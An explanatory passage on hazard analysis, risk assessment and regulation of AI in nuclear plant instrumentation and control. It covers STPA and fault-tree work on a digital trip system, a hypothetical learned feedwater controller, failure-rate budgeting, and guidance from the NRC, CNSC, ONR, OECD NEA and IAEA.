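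*A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2020) combines STPA with fault trees. It applies them to a digital trip system with four redundant divisions, similar to those in modern plants. The system used conventional software, not AI.

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) usually leave redundancy until the last step, which can hide common-cause failures. One team instead drew a separate layer of the control diagram for each level of redundancy. They built a fault tree of hardware failures, then added basic events for the relevant unsafe commands and for identical processors all making the same mistake.

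The analysis identified 196 unsafe commands. About 1.18 million combinations of up to six failures would stop the reactor from tripping, but the smallest combinations are the most informative.

| Ways of tripping the reactor included in the model | Fewest failures that defeat them | Combinations of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Main automatic system | 1 | 13 |
| Main and backup automatic systems | 2 | 52 |
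| Both automatic systems, plus operators in the main control room and a remote shutdown room | 4 | 468 |

All 13 single points of failure are common-cause failures. Five are in hardware, including the 1983 Salem failure of the devices that should open the trip breakers when their voltage drops. The other eight are in software. Four kinds of module can each fail in two ways, with identical copies either never sending the trip command or sending it too late.

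For example, one kind of module compares readings with the trip limits. If the steam generator pressure readings are all wrong in the same way, every copy of the module classifies the pressure as acceptable and does not signal a trip, even though none of them has broken.

The numbers in the table multiply exactly (13 × 4 = 52, and 52 × 9 = 468), as they would if the four ways of tripping the reactor shared no cause of failure. An AI adviser could introduce a shared cause. If operators in both rooms relied on the same wrong diagnosis, one error could keep both from tripping the reactor, and three failures would be enough to prevent a trip instead of four.

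Shorthill and colleagues assumed that all modules with the same function were identical, so their count is too pessimistic for a plant that uses different software in different divisions. However, they cite earlier research showing that programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. Two neural networks trained on the same plant's data would probably share even more weaknesses.

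### An AI feedwater controller

The same four questions apply to a learned controller. Suppose the controller sets the flow of feedwater to a steam generator, which must receive as much water as it boils away. The nearest tested example is the chemical-plant tank that Bye describes, but a steam generator is harder to control because its water level can be misleading. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure drops, bubbles in the water expand, and the level rises even though the generator is losing water. Cold feedwater collapses bubbles, so the level falls at first even though the generator is gaining water.

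In every row of this hypothetical table, the sensors, valves and processors all work.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Possible cause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | Flow stays the same when steam demand jumps | The controller treats the swollen level as spare water | The level drops, the reactor trips and backup feedwater starts |
| Given but not needed | Flow rises when the generator already has enough water | Training data came from full power, where cold water affects the level less | Water may reach the turbine, and extra cooling of the reactor adds reactivity |
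| Wrong timing | Flow rises a minute late | The controller averages its readings to remove noise | The level swings, possibly far enough for a trip |
| Wrong duration | Flow stays high after the level has recovered | The training reward did not penalize overshoot | Overfilling, and thermal cycling of the pipes |

A steam generator that receives 750 megawatts of heat boils away about 410 kilograms of water a second. If the controller supplies 10% too little water, the generator loses about 2.5 tonnes a minute. With a low-level trip set at a loss of 10 tonnes, operators would have roughly four minutes before the reactor trips.

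Analysts turn each row into a requirement. For example, they could forbid the controller from reducing flow for 30 seconds after steam demand rises, unless the water level is near its upper limit. A simple conventional program could enforce that rule without any information about the network.

The third column is the hardest to fill in for a learned controller. Engineers can read a conventional program to find out why it gave a command. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the root cause of a learned system's failure may be in its data, training process or architecture, and observing failures in operation may not reveal it. The paper therefore proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on automatic emergency braking in cars.

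*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA also takes a lot of expert labour. It can find only the hazards that the analysts think of, and it doesn't estimate how often any of them will occur.

### Why risk assessment has no failure rate for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment needs estimates of how likely components are to fail. For a pump, analysts divide the number of recorded failures by the hours of operation or the number of starts. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

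Estimating failure probabilities was already a problem for conventional software. Shorthill and colleagues recall that in 1997 the US National Research Council reported doubts among software experts about whether such probabilities made sense for software at all. A pump can fail at random as it wears, but a program with a fixed response fails whenever it receives an input it handles wrongly, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs occur. Framatome's load-following networks, for example, did far worse when demand suddenly reversed, so their overall failure rate depends on how often demand reverses that way.

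Retraining causes another difficulty, because the new version may behave differently and the old version's record may no longer apply.

Analysts also can't assume that a human reviewer will catch the AI's errors. Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that accurate systems lead experts to check less and consider fewer explanations. Analysts can't treat the AI's errors and the reviewer's as independent, just as they can't treat the errors of two operators who read the same advice as independent.

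Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, propose scoring each prediction separately, according to how close it is to the training data:

r = Q × (average of K over the N nearest training examples)

Here, r is the estimated chance that the prediction is right, Q is the model's success rate on its training data, and K measures closeness, from 1 for an identical example to 0 for a very distant one. Suppose engineers set K to 0.2 for an example 10 °C away. The method's standard formula then gives a K of 0.45 at 5 °C and 0.04 at 20 °C. If Q is 98% and the nearest examples are all 5 °C away, r is 0.44. A control system that required an r of at least 0.5 would reject the prediction and use a conventional method.

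The team applied this to a neural network that estimated peak fuel temperature in simulated accidents at EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. The network was trained on 125 simulated losses of coolant flow. The tests included accidents with hotter or colder fuel than any in the training data.

This is a sensible way to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but r is not a measured failure rate. It depends on the engineers' judgment of how far each training example applies, and the team did not study how to set the threshold for rejection. A false reading from a sensor stuck at a familiar value could also receive a high score because it looks just like the training data.

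Analysts can instead work backwards and calculate how often the AI could fail before the risk became unacceptable:

allowed failures per year = risk budget / chance that one failure leads to core damage

Suppose a plant allows the feedwater controller to add one core-damage accident per million years, which is 1% of the usual US target. If one loss of feedwater in 100,000 leads to core damage, the controller can cause at most one loss every ten years. To show this with 95% confidence, plants would need about 30 reactor-years of operation without such a failure.

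If the error that misleads the controller can also delay the backup feedwater, so that one loss of feedwater in 1,000 leads to core damage, the controller must fail no more than once in 1,000 years. Collecting the evidence for that would take 3,000 reactor-years, or about 32 years if all 94 US reactors used the same unchanged controller. Keeping the backup independent is therefore much more practical than proving that the AI almost never fails.

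### The US, UK and Canadian paper

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sets out principles but states that it is neither a requirement nor official guidance. It sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious their failure would be.

| Region | Autonomy | Effect of failure on safety or security | Example |
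|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI informs people's decisions | Little or none | A tool that suggests cuts in turbine maintenance |
| 2 | AI acts, with little or no human involvement | Little or none | A controller for ordinary cooling-water pumps |
| 3 | AI informs people's decisions | Could be significant | A tool for maintaining safety systems |
| 4 | AI acts, with little or no human involvement | Could be significant | AI-optimized control and protection |

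The regulators gave the examples for regions 3 and 4, and the cooling-water controller is an added illustration. The regulators used the turbine tool to show that a low-risk label can be wrong. If the tool recommends too little maintenance, the turbine may trip more often. Each trip can also trip the reactor and place another demand on the safety systems.

In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output before they act on it, but an error they miss could still be serious. In region 4, they may not have enough time to check, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage.

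The time people have to check an AI's output should therefore matter more than the AI's formal role. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the emergency injection about two and a half minutes after it started. If a crew has only that long to check a recommendation, an AI adviser in the control room is closer to region 4, even though its role of only informing people suggests region 3.

The regulators' main advice is to use the simplest suitable technology and rely on the design of the whole system, because nobody can yet establish how reliable the AI is. For instance, if conventional equipment restricts the AI's output to a safe range, the AI can fail without causing harm. The regulators think some uses would be very hard to justify because of the consequences of failure. Other uses may be worth some risk, such as having a robot handle hazardous material in a sealed glove box to spare workers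 a radiation dose.

They also warned against using a model for a new job without testing it again. For example, if a camera system was trained to spot fires in an ordinary building, conditions in a room full of safety equipment could differ from those in its training data.

The chart grades one use at a time, though the regulators mention that AI deployed at several reactors could cause common-cause failures. They also acknowledge that the chart doesn't quantify risk. The NRC's later risk-informed graded approach to monitoring software also considers how well proven the technology is.

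### The NRC's gap assessment

In October 2024 the NRC published a review of whether its rules could accommodate AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the NRC's regulations. The institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether a reviewer would have enough guidance to evaluate it.

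The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories.

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does something AI could do |
| Special computations | Reviewers lack guidance on calculations made with AI |
| Testing before and during initial operation | AI may need extra tests, including of how it fails |
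| Control-room habitability | If no one works there, the aim may shift to protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out these tasks |
| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate in general, but AI may need additional guidance |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn and when AI should hand over control |

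More guides fall under periodic testing than under any other category. There, a monitor could replace a quarterly pump test and leave a latent failure undetected.

Most of the regulations require an action to be completed without specifying that a human must do it, and most don't prescribe a method of calculation. The exceptions are the rules for modeling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), which require models based on physics. A plant therefore could not simply substitute a neural network for the analysis showing that cladding stays below 2,200 °F in a loss-of-coolant accident.

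The NRC found its regulatory framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. This finding concerns the rules and doesn't show that any particular AI system is safe. A rule flexible enough to permit AI can still give reviewers few criteria for checking a system.

Dennis (2025) reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The NRC working group considered nine options and preferred five kinds of guidance, from an internal desk guide to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It found the other four less desirable: making no changes, writing new regulations, revising the old guides one by one, and relying on professional standards for AI, which don't readily address the regulatory gaps.

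The contractor's recommendations included tests for rare events and designs that fail safely. According to Nuclear Engineering International, such a design should detect inputs very different from the training data, identify abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. The NRC's own anomaly detector illustrates the need for this, because it could not tell an unanticipated leak from normal operation.

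The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", abbreviated SI, on its web page about this work, which was updated on 5 November 2026. An earlier version used "artificial intelligence" in nearly identical passages. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the projects on the page include ordinary machine learning for planning inspections. The page doesn't define the new term, and it still refers to the agency's "Artificial Intelligence Project Plan".

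### RegLab's hypothetical anomaly detector

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a project called RegLab in which regulators, plant operators and developers discuss a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. The first full cycle dealt with AI that monitors live data from many sensors for unusual behaviour. About 30 people attended its main workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, and organizations from seven countries take part in the project.

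The hypothetical detector had four purposes: to find faults early, to track the plant's changing risk, to plan maintenance, and to justify operating closer to the plant's limits. The last is the most hazardous because a smaller margin removes some of the plant's existing protection, leaving less room for error if the detector misses a fault. A detector that only adds warnings can leave that protection in place.

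OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describe how participants worked through a mock safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high. They wanted both explanations that people could audit and defence in depth.

This conclusion seems right, because an explanation can accurately describe how a detector reached a wrong answer. Suppose a detector reports a pump as healthy and gives the normal bearing temperature as its reason. If the temperature sensor is stuck, the detector did rely on that reading, but the bearing may still be overheating.

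Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes safeguards that participants suggested. A physics model or a set of fixed rules could check the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second analysis alongside a conventional one. They also suggested that the AI should be used only within the conditions it was trained on, and that someone independent should verify its data. If the AI and the physics model both relied on the same stuck sensor, they might make the same mistake, so the check would also need different measurements.

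The report recommended that experts develop guidance on how to test AI, how to state its uncertainty, and when a plant may use it. RegLab collected informed opinions but didn't test a working detector, so it offers no evidence about how often one would fail. The exercise was still useful because regulators and developers could raise disagreements about a design before anyone had paid to build it.

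### IAEA guidance and US rules for new reactors

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, describes regulatory requirements for AI as "nascent". It advises developers to start by asking what could go wrong, what the consequences would be, how to prevent or reduce them, whether the application needs limits on its use, and whether defence in depth is available if it fails. The document gives experts' views and doesn't represent a consensus of the agency's member states.

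It distinguishes between systems in which a person takes part in each decision, systems that a person only supervises, and systems that run with little or no human involvement. When people are part of the operation, developers should evaluate their performance together with the AI's. This is good advice, because wrong suggestions sharply reduced the radiologists' accuracy.

The IAEA warns that normal changes at a plant can make training data outdated. An AI system can therefore become less reliable even if nobody has changed it and no equipment has failed, so it needs monitoring after deployment as well as approval beforehand.

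In the United States, how autonomously an AI may run a reactor depends partly on the rules about who may operate one. At existing plants, only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may manipulate the controls. The NRC's newer Part 53 licensing framework allows reduced staffing at some advanced reactors, and the proposed Part 57 could lead to autonomous operation of microreactors.

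These frameworks could remove some of the conflicts over manual actions that the gap assessment identified. But permission to run a reactor with fewer people doesn't show that a learned controller is reliable. The applicant still has to show that the reactor stays safe when the controller is wrong, which is easier if passive cooling and a separate trip system are enough to protect it.

### Existing rules or AI-specific ones

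Supporters of the existing rules argue that a safety requirement should describe what the plant must achieve, whatever technology it uses. Bye holds that plants should verify and validate a system to the same standard whatever is inside it. On this view, a requirement that a trip system be extremely reliable already excludes any AI that can't be shown to meet it, so no special rule is needed.

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, notes that AI in a plant's control system runs on digital equipment, which must already meet requirements based on its function and safety class. The report favors new guidance over new regulations because guidance can fill gaps without adding regulatory uncertainty. Dennis told an audience in early 2025 that current regulations were "fairly flexible", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear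 Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

Those who want AI-specific requirements reply that the existing ones assume conventional software. A reviewer of conventional code can ask for its specification and trace each line to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so the reviewer also needs to know where the data came from, which conditions it omits and what happens after retraining. The US, UK and Canadian regulators wrote that current standards don't provide enough assurance for AI in high-consequence uses. They also doubted that nuclear standards for AI would be ready soon, because the technology changes fast.

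Guerra and Khlaaf oppose any use of language models for nuclear safety documents. Most other critics want better evidence and clearer guidance, as do many supporters of the existing rules. In practice, these two groups disagree mainly about whether that evidence should be mandatory.

It seems best to keep the same safety targets for every technology and add binding AI-specific rules on the evidence needed for high-consequence uses. These rules could require a plant to record its training data, define the conditions in which the model may operate, and repeat its tests after every retraining. Guidance would probably be enough for a document search tool.

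US nuclear plants may make many changes without the NRC's prior approval if, among other conditions, the change doesn't increase the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction more than minimally. An engineer who wants to replace a conventional feedwater controller with one that uses machine learning must judge whether the change meets that condition. The rule applies to any technology, but without an accepted failure rate for the new controller, the engineer would have to rely on limits and backups that work even when the AI is wrong.
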